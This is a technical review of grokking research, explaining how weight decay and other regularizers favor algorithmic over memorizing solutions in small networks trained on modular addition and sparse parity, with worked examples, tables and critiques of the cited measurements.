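# Which regularizers push neural networks toward algorithmic rather than memorizing solutions

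## Two ways to fit the same data, and how to tell them apart

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the network's outputs match the known answers for a set of examples, the training set. Most networks have far more weights than this requires, so many settings of the weights fit the training set equally well, and two of them can produce different outputs for every input outside it.

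In an algorithmic, or general, solution, the weights compute the rule behind the data, so the network is also right on unseen inputs. In a memorizing solution, the weights reproduce each training answer separately, and the network fails on unseen inputs. A regularizer is anything a researcher adds to or changes in training that favors some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Random noise during training and penalties on large weights are explicit regularizers. The amount of data, the mix of tasks and the design of the network can have a similar effect without anyone intending it, and these count as implicit regularizers.

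Much of the research on this choice uses addition modulo a prime number p, because researchers know the rule exactly and can check every possible input. Adding modulo p means adding two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1 and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 gives 2. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used p = 113, which gives a table of 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs. They trained on 30% of the table, about 3,830 pairs, and tested on the rest. The network receives each number as a bare symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4, or that the symbols stand for quantities.

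A lookup table of the training pairs would score 100% on those pairs. It has no entry for a held-out pair, so it can only guess the answer, and a guess is right 1 time in 113. The addition rule scores 100% on both the training and held-out pairs.

One complication is that a + b equals b + a. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 75% of the table for p = 23. Once the network had memorized the training pairs, it also got their mirror images in the test set right, but it failed completely on pairs that were not in the training set in either order. If a network trains on a random 30% of the table, about 30% of the held-out pairs have their mirror image in the training set, so a network that memorizes and ignores the order of its inputs could reach about 30% held-out accuracy without learning addition. Liu, Kitouni and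 colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, avoid the problem by counting (a, b) and (b, a) as one example, which leaves p(p + 1)/2 examples.

### Loss, penalties and norms

Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the network is. In modular addition, the network gives a score, or logit, to each of the p possible answers, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, averaged over the examples. With 113 possible answers, the loss is about 4.73 if the probability is spread evenly and 0.01 if the correct answer gets 99%. This loss never reaches zero, as Nanda and colleagues point out, so training keeps changing the weights after every training answer is correct. A network can therefore change from one solution to another long after it has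 fitted the data.

A penalty term adds a second cost, and training then lowers the sum:

total = loss on the examples + λ × size of the weights

λ sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. Two norms are common measures of the weights' size. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and an unqualified "weight norm" means this one. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

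An ℓ1 penalty and a penalty on squared weights favor different solutions. In a network with two weights, the settings (2, 0) and (1, 1) both have an ℓ1 norm of 2, but the sum of squares is 4 for (2, 0) and 2 for (1, 1). The squared penalty therefore favors many small weights over a few large ones. Its pull on a weight also weakens as the weight shrinks. An ℓ1 penalty pulls equally hard on large and small weights, which drives many of them to zero or very near it and leaves a sparse network.

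Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In AdamW, the training procedure used in most of the experiments here, this shrinkage is separate from the loss. A weight θ loses ηλθ per step, where η is the learning rate (the step size). Nanda and colleagues used η = 0.001 and λ = 1, so each weight lost 0.1% per step and would have halved in about 700 steps without updates from the loss. Values of λ can't be compared directly across different penalties. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (Lin and Wang, 2026) used weight decay between 1.5 and 5 on three tasks, and an ℓ1 penalty with λ = 0.000005 on another.

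### Grokking

Small arithmetic tasks became popular for this research after Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported in *Grokking* that held-out accuracy sometimes starts to climb from chance toward 100% long after a network has fitted its training data. They named this effect grokking. The grokking delay is the number of training steps between fitting the training data and the start of the climb in held-out accuracy.

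Power and colleagues' best-known curve comes from division modulo 97, with half the table used for training. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up. Held-out loss got worse between roughly step 100 and step 100,000 before it came down. They ran this example without weight decay to show how late generalization can begin, but weight decay mattered a great deal in their other runs.

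Long delays were typical when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalize. With more data, the two accuracy curves rose roughly together. The network failed to generalize on some operations. For example, it only memorized x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even when trained on 95% of the table.

The term *grokking* is now used loosely. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, reserves it for a large delay between fitting the training data and generalizing, and warns against applying it to every late improvement in a validation curve. The measured delay also depends on the accuracy thresholds chosen. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures from the first epoch (one pass through the training data) with 99% training accuracy to the first with 98% held-out accuracy, and records a delay of zero when the network generalizes at once.

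### The Fourier algorithm

Nanda and colleagues worked out how a network that had generalized added its two inputs, by examining its weights and internal activity. The network was a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the kind of network behind current language models. It had an attention layer, which combined information from the two inputs, followed by a layer of 512 neurons. It fitted its training pairs within about 1,400 epochs and generalized after around 10,000.

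The method uses waves. Choose a whole number k, the frequency, and let w = 2πk/p.

1. The network turns the input a into the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), and does the same for b. This places the p numbers around a circle, so that each number becomes an angle.
2. The attention and neuron layers multiply these values together, which yields the wave for the sum: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
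3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights form cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a + b − c)). This reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when c is the correct remainder.

The division by p needs no step of its own, since an angle that passes a full turn starts again from zero.

Take p = 7, k = 1 and the sum 5 + 4. The wave values are cos(5w) = −0.223 and sin(5w) = −0.975 for the first number, and cos(4w) = −0.901 and sin(4w) = −0.434 for the second. The first identity gives (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) = −0.223, and the second gives 0.975. These are the cosine and sine of 2w, the angle that belongs to the number 2. The scores for the seven candidates are then:

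| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The peak is at 2, the right answer. With p = 113, a single wave separates the candidates much less clearly. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998. Frequency 35 scores −0.990 at the same wrong answer, so the two waves sum to about 0 there, compared with 2 at the right answer. An answer wrong by 16 scores high on both waves (0.994 and 0.961), but a third wave, at frequency 52, is negative there. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Four more networks, started from different random weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, and the frequencies differed between networks.

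Waves inside a network could be a by-product, so deleting frequencies from its output gives stronger evidence. Removing the key frequencies made the network worse than random guessing. Removing all the others lowered its loss by 70%, which means they were mostly noise.

He and colleagues explained how the neurons' outputs combine. Each neuron in their network handled one frequency, and its output mixed the useful term cos(w(a + b − c)) with unwanted terms that depend on the neuron's phase, the point at which its wave starts. When many neurons have evenly spread phases, most of the unwanted terms cancel. Small false peaks remain at 2a and 2b, but they are always lower than the true one.

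Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the method above the Clock and found that networks can also add correctly by another method, the Pizza. A Pizza network averages the two points on the circle and determines which slice of the disk the midpoint falls in. It uses absolute values where the Clock uses multiplication, and its score has an extra factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. This factor is close to zero when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, so the network runs several circles in parallel to compensate. The two methods may be more alike than they seem, since *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both as versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from several partial clues about it.

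### What the measures can show

Held-out accuracy is the simplest test of whether a network has learned the general solution, provided mirror pairs do not inflate it. It cannot show which rule the network uses, since Clock and Pizza networks both answer correctly. It also does not detect changes inside the network that occur before its answers change.

Nanda and colleagues built two measures to cover that gap. Both use a Fourier transform to write the network's full table of outputs as a sum of waves. The restricted loss is computed from only a constant and the waves for a + b at the key frequencies. If it is low, the general mechanism can solve the task on its own. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after the key frequencies are deleted. Memorized answers should be spread thinly over all the frequencies, so the deletion barely harms a memorizing network, while a network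 that relies on the rule has a high loss.

The two measures showed three phases of training in their main run. Up to epoch 1,400 the network memorized, and the excluded loss fell along with the training loss. From 1,400 to 9,400 the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, although the ordinary training and test losses barely changed. The test loss dropped suddenly only between 9,400 and 14,000, as the memorized part disappeared. The general mechanism had therefore been forming for thousands of epochs before it was visible in the accuracy.

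Researchers can build these measures only if they already know the finished mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that they typically derive such measures from the end state and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. The measures are also task-specific. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes alternatives that need no knowledge of the task, but acknowledges that these reveal less about the algorithm. Task-specific measures may also give little early warning. Lin and Wang adapted the restricted loss to a task in which the network decides whether two numbers have the same parity. They picked runs in which at least 5,000 epochs passed between fitting the training data and the first clear rise in test accuracy. In the four runs they examined with the restricted loss, it moved only about 50 epochs before the test loss did.

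The Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality in economics, can also measure how unequally the strength of a set of weights is spread across frequencies. It is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 when a few have nearly all the strength. If five frequencies out of 56 shared all the strength equally, it would be about 0.91. Nanda and colleagues measured 0.62 to 0.80 in the input weights of networks trained on 40% to 90% of the table. A high value is consistent with the Fourier algorithm but does not prove it, because the coefficient measures only how concentrated the weights are, not what the network does with the waves. A low value might only mean that the network organizes its computation by something other than frequency.

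Fraction of variance explained is the share of the variation in a network's output that a formula accounts for, so 100% is a perfect match. In Nanda and colleagues' main network, a weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Such a number means little unless a rival formula is tested too. Zhong and colleagues took a Pizza network, reduced its input representation to one circle at a time, and tested both formulas on the output. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance, but the Clock formula, which is wrong for this network, still explained about 75%.

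A low figure does not mean the answers are wrong either. One network that Nanda and colleagues trained on 80% of the table was more than 99.95% accurate on unseen pairs, yet the cosine formula explained only 64% of the variance in its logits.

### Selection, speed and readability

Claims that a regularizer "helps generalization" can refer to three different effects, and the comparisons in the rest of this report keep them apart.

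Selection is whether training ends in the general solution at all. Liu and colleagues classify runs by whether accuracy passes 90% within 100,000 steps. If a run passes on both training and held-out data, it counts as "comprehension" when the two moments are less than 1,000 steps apart and as grokking when the gap is longer. A run that passes only on the training data counts as memorization, and one that passes on neither counts as "confusion". These labels depend heavily on the time limit. Power and colleagues' division run would count as memorization, because its held-out accuracy had barely begun to rise at step 100,000. No finite run can show that a network would never generalize. The outcome also depends on chance. Of 1,000 runs that Lin and Wang started on their odd-and-even task, 177 ended with test accuracy of 95% or more, so comparing one run with a regularizer to one without it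 gives only weak evidence of the regularizer's effect.

Speed is how soon the general solution arrives, and the grokking delay can be a misleading measure of it. A regularizer that only makes the network fit the training data more slowly shortens the delay, even if generalization comes at the same step as before. A delay of zero means that grokking is absent, which is the best possible result for a network that generalizes. The step at which held-out accuracy passes a fixed threshold is usually safer to compare.

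A network is readable to the extent that a short description a person can understand accounts for what it computes. The fraction of variance explained is the closest measure of this, and the Gini coefficient helps. Readability can vary with the regularizer even among networks that all answer correctly. It can also keep changing after accuracy stops changing, so it matters when it is measured. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) tracked the effective rank of the input weights, which is roughly the number of independent directions they use significantly. In small networks without attention, the effective rank at grokking was three to five times its value after long further training; in transformers it was 1.3 to 1.5 times as high. Two of the small networks had nearly the same effective rank at grokking, about 46 and 48. Much later, the first, which never fully generalized, was at about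 42, and the second had fallen to about 12.

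## How weight decay favors a shared rule

Weight decay acts on all weights alike, whatever they compute, but it can still favor a rule over memorized answers because the two need different amounts of weight. A network that stores its training answers separately needs extra weight for each new example, while a network that computes the rule already gets new examples right and can keep its weights as they are. With few examples, memorizing may need less total weight. As examples accumulate, it can come to need more than the rule does, and weight decay then favors the rule.

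### The two costs in a small network

Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, built two kinds of network by hand for which both weight decay penalties can be calculated exactly. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of the first two. Both kinds of network have one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. An output weight then multiplies this value.

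The memorizing network has one neuron for each training example. The neuron's input weights are the example multiplied by a scale r, its bias is −r(d − 1), and its output weight is the stored answer divided by r. For d = 10 and r = 1, the weighted sum on the neuron's own example is 10 and the bias is −9, so the neuron outputs 1 and the network gives the stored answer. Any other input differs in at least one place, so the weighted sum is at most 8 and the neuron outputs zero. The network therefore outputs zero for every input outside the training set. The squared weights of one neuron are 10 for the inputs, 81 for the bias and 1 for the output, so each example adds 92 to the network's squared norm.

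The rule network uses only the first C inputs and has one neuron for each of their 2^C possible patterns. With C = 2, it has four neurons, each adding 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 to the weight decay penalty, for a total of 16. It is correct on all 1,024 possible inputs, and its penalty is smaller than that for memorizing a single example.

A rule network that also reads irrelevant inputs is just as accurate but costs far more, since it needs a separate neuron for every pattern of the inputs it reads. Harwani's formula for the total is 2^C × (r²(C + (C − 1)²) + 1/r²), which gives these costs for d = 10 and r = 1:

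| Inputs read (C) | Neurons | Cost per neuron | Total cost | Cheaper than memorizing from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 1 example |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 224 | 3 examples |
| 6 | 64 | 32 | 2,048 | 23 examples |
| 8 | 256 | 58 | 14,848 | 162 examples |
| 10 | 1,024 | 92 | 94,208 | never |

The network that reads eight inputs has the same squared-weight penalty as the memorizing network at 14,848 / 92 = 161.4 examples. With 161 examples or fewer, the penalty favors the memorizing network, even though the eight-input network is correct on every possible input. The network that reads all ten inputs is a lookup table of every possible input, so its penalty can at best equal the memorizing network's.

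The break-even point depends somewhat on r. Changing r doesn't change either network's outputs, so weight decay could push each network to the value of r that minimizes its penalty. By the same formulas, memorizing would then add a penalty of about 19.1 per example, and the eight-input rule network would have a total penalty of about 3,866, so the two would break even near 203 examples. The two-input network would have a penalty of about 13.9, which is still lower than that of memorizing from the first example.

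These solutions were built by hand, and Harwani does not show that training finds either of them. Other networks of both kinds may have lower weight-decay penalties. The construction proves only that such a gap in penalty is possible, and that being correct on every input does not guarantee a low penalty.

### Circuit efficiency

A trained network can contain both a partial rule and some memorized answers. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) treats these as two circuits, parts of the network that each carry out one identifiable computation. The network's logits are the sum of the two circuits' contributions. One circuit is more efficient than another if it produces the correct output more confidently with the same weight norm.

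Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so more confidence in the correct answer always lowers it. With 113 possible answers, a correct logit 5 above all the others gives a loss of 0.56, and one 10 above gives 0.005. Larger logits normally require larger weights, which weight decay opposes. Training settles where the two effects balance. If one circuit produces more confidence than another for the same weight norm, strengthening it and weakening the other lowers the total of loss and penalty.

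Varma and colleagues give three conditions that together produce a late switch from memorizing to generalizing:

1. The task has a general circuit that does well on both training and unseen data, and a memorizing circuit that does well only on training data.
2. The general circuit is more efficient.
3. The general circuit takes longer to learn.

They tested these conditions in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, a general one that was right on all inputs and a memorizing one that was right only on the training inputs. Gradient descent adjusted how much each table contributed to the output. When the general table had half the norm of the memorizing one (1 versus 2) but a slower start, its contribution began to grow noticeably around step 2,500, and it then displaced the memorizing table. When they raised the general table's norm to 4, its contribution never grew and the test loss stayed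 high. When both tables started equally fast, the test loss fell together with the training loss. In this model, efficiency determines which table prevails, and the difference in learning speed affects only how long generalization is delayed.

Whether the switch is complete depends on how norm grows with strength. In a ReLU network with κ layers and no biases, multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^κ. A circuit at strength s therefore has norm s^(1/κ) × P, where P is its norm at strength 1. Varma and colleagues proved that if κ is 2 or more, the lowest total gives all the strength to the circuit with the smallest P. If κ is below 2, every circuit keeps some strength, in proportion to P^(−2κ/(2 − κ)). Their simulation used κ = 1.2, which makes the exponent −3, so a general circuit with half the P of the memorizing circuit gets eight times its strength. The proof assumes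 that both circuits produce identical logits on the training data, which may not be true in a real network.

The general circuit can be more efficient because it does not need extra weight to fit new examples. Suppose a network has fitted D examples, and a researcher adds one more. A general circuit already answers the new example correctly, while a memorizing circuit nearly always needs extra weight to fit it, which lowers its efficiency. This implies a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient. It also implies that λ should not affect which circuit is more efficient, although it does affect how long the switch takes.

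Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113 with one-layer transformers. They trained some networks on random answers, which leave no rule to find, so that these networks could only memorize. To get networks that only generalized, they trained others on large datasets and kept those in which the waves of the Fourier algorithm made up more than 95% of the size of the logits. For the same correct logit, the memorizing networks needed a larger weight norm as the dataset grew, while the general networks needed about the same norm at every dataset size. However, results varied a lot with the random starting weights, and some memorizing networks needed a smaller norm than the general ones. The comparison therefore holds on average but may not hold for a particular run.

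Varma and colleagues also tracked the general and memorizing circuits in an ordinary training run. By step 200, training accuracy was perfect and the norm was at its peak. By step 1,500, the norm had fallen and the general circuit contributed more to the correct logit than the memorizing one. Test loss began to fall only around step 3,500, and the network generalized well by step 6,000. The order of events fits the account, but the measurement is rough. The researchers had no description of the memorizing circuit, so they assigned everything outside the waves to it, and they say this tends to overstate the general circuit.

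### Fast fitting, then slow change

Training may not reach the rule even when the rule has the lower total. Several mathematical analyses give the same broad account of training, in which the network fits the data quickly and weight decay then changes the network slowly, over a time proportional to 1/λ.

The simplest case is a model whose output is a weighted sum of two fixed features, the second of which is zero in every training example. Training soon sets the first weight correctly. The second weight has no effect on the training loss, so at that point it is still near its random starting value and causes errors on any input in which the second feature is not zero. Only weight decay changes it. With a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 1, it falls to 1% of its starting value after about 4,600 steps. If the true rule ignores the second feature, the test error disappears over those steps, long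 after the training error has gone.

*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) solves the general version of this case exactly. Some changes to the weights leave all the training predictions unchanged but alter the predictions on unseen inputs. The slow part of the improvement comes entirely from weight decay acting on those directions. In a modular addition experiment, the delay was almost exactly proportional to the time the theory predicts. The theory assumes fixed features, so it cannot explain how a network builds the waves it needs for the Fourier algorithm. It also does not explain why test accuracy jumps so suddenly.

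Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved a similar result for nonlinear models in the limit of very small λ. The weights first follow nearly the same path as they would without weight decay, until they reach a connected set of points where the gradient of the training loss is zero. They then drift along this set toward smaller norms, because the training loss cancels any part of the shrinkage that would worsen the fit. The theorem is only about the norm, and Boursier and colleagues point out that it does not by itself imply a lower test loss. It also excludes classification tasks that the network can fit perfectly, such as modular addition with cross-entropy, because without weight decay the weights would grow forever.

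In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) studied classification with networks whose initial weights are multiplied by a large factor α. At first, tiny changes in the direction of the weights are enough to fit the data, so the network behaves like a model with fixed, random features. Weight decay of strength λ shrinks the weights roughly as αe^(−λt), where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. Around t = (log α)/λ, the weights reach ordinary size and tiny changes of direction no longer suffice. The network then has to learn features, and it moves toward a solution with a small norm for its level of confidence. Lyu and colleagues proved that this transition is sharp and that the network meets the first-order conditions for the best such solution, but not that it reaches that solution.

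In one of their experiments, a two-layer network learned addition modulo 97 with a learning rate of 0.002 and λ = 0.0001, so 1/(learning rate × λ) was 5 million steps. It fitted the training pairs within a million steps and generalized between then and step 10 million. Larger starting weights delayed generalization. In another experiment, a model had to complete a scaled 97 × 97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries. It fitted those entries in about 10 steps, but the test loss dropped only after about a million. The theory predicts that such a model fills every unknown entry with zero during the long first phase.

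In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026), Pracher, de Jong and colleagues argue that weight decay plays a more active part in learning the rule. Weight decay keeps the outputs slightly short of their targets, so some error remains even when every answer is correct. In a two-layer network trained on squared error, a fraction 2λ/(Λ + 2λ) of each component of the target remains as error, where λ is the strength of weight decay and Λ is how strongly the network's current features can adjust that component. With λ = 0.01, about 2% of a component with Λ = 1 remains as error, compared with 50% of a component with Λ = 0.02. The relative error is therefore largest in the components that the network represents worst. These errors continue to drive learning, which strengthens the waves that the rule needs.

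This growth also takes a time proportional to 1/(learning rate × λ), so the timing of a run does not distinguish a network that is learning new features from one that is only shrinking useless weights. The theory predicts that too much weight decay stops the waves from growing, and that even more weight decay prevents the network from fitting the data. Pracher and colleagues found the predicted timing and both limits in a large grid of modular addition runs. Their derivation follows one wave at a time and assumes that correcting a wave's error strengthens that wave. This assumption fits what they observed but does not follow from the network's design.

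Measurements of the norm during training mostly agree with the two-phase picture. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked 14 runs with a real delay between memorization and generalization, and in all of them the norm was lower when the network generalized than when it had memorized. Networks whose norm fell faster generalized sooner, but the norm at memorization did not predict the delay. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) measured the part of the norm that does not affect the training outputs, on addition modulo 31. Every configuration that generalized ended with a smaller value than every one that memorized, but no single threshold separated the two groups early in training.

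The first phase also depends on the training procedure. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), networks trained with AdamW memorized the training data first, and then their weights shrank toward the Fourier solution. Plain gradient descent with the same learning rate and λ failed in all five runs because weight decay drove the weights almost to zero before the network had memorized anything. Under AdamW, the norm shrank about 41% faster than it would have from weight decay alone, so updates from the training loss must have contributed.

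### Why the cheapest solution uses waves

In a ReLU network without biases, halving all the weights shrinks the logits but leaves every answer the same. Lyu and colleagues note that the norm alone therefore cannot determine whether such a network generalizes. The norm has to be compared with the margin, which is the gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong one at the training example where that gap is smallest. Finding the smallest weights that reach a given margin is equivalent to finding the largest margin for a given norm. As λ approaches zero, the weights that minimize the loss plus the penalty approach the largest possible margin for their norm.

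In *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023), Morwani, Edelman and colleagues worked out the structure of the largest-margin network for modular addition. Their network has one hidden layer, in which each neuron adds a weight for the first number to a weight for the second, squares the sum, and multiplies the result by a weight for each possible answer. They proved that any largest-margin network has the components of the Fourier algorithm: in each neuron, all three sets of weights are waves of the same frequency, and the phases of the two input waves add up to the phase of the output wave.

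A neuron produces the most margin for a given norm when it concentrates on a single frequency. Its contribution to the average margin is a sum over frequencies, and each term is the product of three strengths, one from each set of weights. Suppose the squared strengths in each set add up to 1. If all three sets use only one frequency, the total is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If they divide the squared strength equally between two frequencies, each strength is 0.71, each product is 0.35, and the total is 0.71.

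The theorem applies only to networks with at least 4(p − 1) hidden neurons, which is 448 for p = 113. Its norm is the cube root of the sum of the cubed ℓ2 norms of each neuron's weights, which differs from the norm that ordinary weight decay penalizes. It suits a neuron whose output grows eightfold when its weights double, because the neuron's cubed norm then grows in proportion to its output.

Morwani and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 71 to see how much these conditions matter. With squared activations and the matching penalty, nearly every neuron had almost all its strength at one frequency. In a ReLU network with an ordinary ℓ2 penalty, the strongest frequency typically had about 90% of a neuron's strength, so the prediction nearly held outside the proof's conditions. The prediction that the largest-margin network must use every frequency fits less well. For p = 113 that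 would be 56 frequencies, but the transformers that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used between three and five.

The theorem also assumes that the network trains on the full table. With no unseen pairs, every network that fits the data is correct, including a complete lookup table. The theorem therefore explains why waves have a lower value of this norm than other correct solutions, but it does not compare them with solutions that memorize part of the table. The evidence for that comparison comes from the norms that Varma and colleagues measured.

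The same method gives a similar result for sparse parity, a task in which the answer is the product of k inputs out of n, each +1 or −1. With a suitable activation function and norm, the largest-margin network has nonzero weights only on the k relevant inputs. Harwani's task is the case k = 2. In the table above, the rule network with the smallest weight penalty also uses only the relevant inputs.

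### When the rule is not cheaper

Weight decay favors a rule only if, for the given network and amount of data, implementing the rule takes a smaller weight norm than memorizing the data. Lyu and colleagues showed how much this depends on the task. They used a network that computes a weighted sum of its inputs, in which each effective weight is the difference of two squared trained weights. Penalizing the squares of the trained weights then acts like an ℓ1 penalty on the effective weights, so it favors rules that use few inputs.

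In one task, the true rule used 3 of 100,000 inputs. The network fitted its 256 training examples but failed on unseen ones, and only later reached 100% test accuracy. In another task, the true rule generally used all the inputs, and the two classes were far apart. The network reached 100% training and test accuracy early on, but after much longer training with weight decay, its test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, which is chance level. Lyu and colleagues call this misgrokking. Weight decay acted as the theory predicts in both tasks, but in the second it favored a wrong solution.

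Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, proved an extreme version for weighted sums with far more inputs than examples, no noise, and a rule that uses few of the inputs. They constructed a family of norms with one adjustable setting. On one side of a threshold in that setting, the smallest-norm solution that fits the data recovers the rule exactly. On the other side, it fits the data equally well, but its error is as large as that of a model that always outputs zero. Having the smallest norm among networks that fit the data therefore doesn't guarantee that a network has found the rule.

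The weight norm that a shared rule requires has to be established separately for each task. For modular addition, both a theorem and measurements indicate that the norm is low. For most other tasks, nobody has described the general circuit exactly enough to calculate its norm. A network's failure to generalize is weak evidence about the norm, since a low-norm rule may be too slow to learn. For instance, Power and colleagues' network may have only memorized x³ + xy² + y because the rule requires a high norm or because the network needed longer training.

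Networks can also generalize without a falling weight norm. *Two Speeds of Learning* cites a network trained on modular addition without weight decay that generalized late while its norm was rising. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) describes similar findings on handwritten digits and film reviews. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete for this reason, and suggest that gradient descent itself also favors efficient circuits, though more weakly than weight decay does.

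## How much weight decay is needed, and generalization without it

An early comparison of weight decay with other changes to training comes from Power and colleagues. They trained a two-layer transformer to combine permutations, the 120 possible orderings of five objects. The network received two permutations and had to name the one that results from applying both in turn, so the full table has 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. They compared nine versions of training, all based on Adam, the optimizer that becomes AdamW with the addition of weight decay:

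- Adam with random batches of examples, at three learning rates (0.0003, 0.001 and 0.003)
- Adam with the whole training set at every step, with and without random noise in the updates
- Adam with small random noise on the weights
- Adam with dropout, which sets a random 10% of the values inside the network to zero at each step
- AdamW with λ = 1, shrinking the weights toward zero or pulling them back toward their starting values

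Every version fitted the training entries within 1,000 to 10,000 steps. Versions trained with weight decay toward zero needed less than half as much data to generalize as most of the others. Decay toward the starting weights was nearly as effective, so a preference for small weights can explain only part of the benefit. Noise also helped, and the learning rate had to be within about a tenfold range. When a large fraction of the data was used for training, the networks generalized to some extent even without weight decay or noise.

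The score was the held-out accuracy a network reached within 100,000 steps, with three runs at each data fraction, so it depends on both which solution a method favors and how fast the network reaches it. On this task, when networks trained on 25% to 30% of the table, each percentage point less data raised the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%. At that rate, a method that works ten times as fast would appear to need about six percentage points less data, even if every method eventually led to the same solution.

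### The useful range

*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* tested eight values of the weight decay coefficient λ, with ten runs each, on addition modulo 97. The networks were one-layer transformers trained on half of the addition table, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001.

| λ | Runs that generalized | Mean step of generalization | Squared norm at memorization | Squared norm later |
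|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,808 | 15,060 |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | 14,686 | 11,877 |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 13,419 | 1,942 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 10,272 | 970 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 6,225 | 568 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 2,648 | 266 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 | 599 | 602 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – | – | 232 |

The runs at the two smallest values may have failed only because they were too short, at 15,000 steps. At λ = 0.01, the norm had already begun to fall. If a straight line through the results for λ between 0.1 and 1.0 held at smaller values, the network would generalize near step 120,000 at λ = 0.01 and after step one million at λ = 0.001. Too little training is a less likely explanation for the failures at the largest values, since some runs at λ = 2.0 continued for more than 40,000 steps.

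Nanda and colleagues saw the same trend when training on 30% of the table for p = 113. Their networks generalized later with λ = 0.3 than with λ = 1, and soonest with λ = 3. In a typical run with no weight decay, the network did not generalize. Its excluded loss did not rise either, so there was no sign that the Fourier mechanism was forming.

The range also shifted with p. For p = 53, Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalized at λ = 1 but did at λ = 5, where every run in the table above failed. For p = 401, they generalized immediately at every tested value from 0.3 to 8.

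Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, found a lower range in a transformer with 11,856 weights. The model was trained on 80 of the 100 pairs for addition modulo 10, and a run counted as a success if its held-out accuracy ever reached 70%. The success rates were 20% at λ = 0, 27% at 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and 0% at 1.0. Ootani reports ten runs per setting, which cannot produce a rate of 27%, but the figure matches a separate set of runs at λ = 0.01, where 81 of 300 succeeded.

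The 70% threshold is low for this task. With a random split, a network that memorizes its 80 training pairs and ignores the order of the two numbers would get about 73% of the held-out pairs right, because the training set contains the reversed versions of those pairs. With a threshold of 80%, the success rates were 20%, 17%, 70% and 0%. Success still peaks at λ = 0.1, but the difference between no decay and λ = 0.01 is well within the noise.

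Ootani also showed that a single run is weak evidence. Using one processor thread instead of four changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. At λ = 0.01, this reversed the outcome of 49 of the 300 runs, while the total number of successes barely changed (74 with one thread and 81 with four).

### Why stronger decay shortens the delay

Weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, so it shrinks the norm by a constant proportion. If the network generalizes once its norm has fallen far enough, the delay follows from the size of the fall:

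delay ≈ (1/γ) × ln(squared norm at memorization / squared norm after generalization)

Here γ is the fraction by which the squared norm falls each step. It is roughly proportional to the learning rate η times the weight decay λ, so doubling λ should halve the delay if the two norms stay the same. In ten runs with λ = 1, *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* measured γ = 0.0014. The formula predicted an average delay of 1,251 steps, and the actual average was 1,000.

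The paper's figure of 41% faster shrinkage under AdamW comes from comparing this γ with ηλ = 0.001, when it should be compared with 2ηλ = 0.002. When every weight falls by 0.1%, the squared norm falls by about 0.2%, so the updates from the training loss must have slowed the shrinkage.

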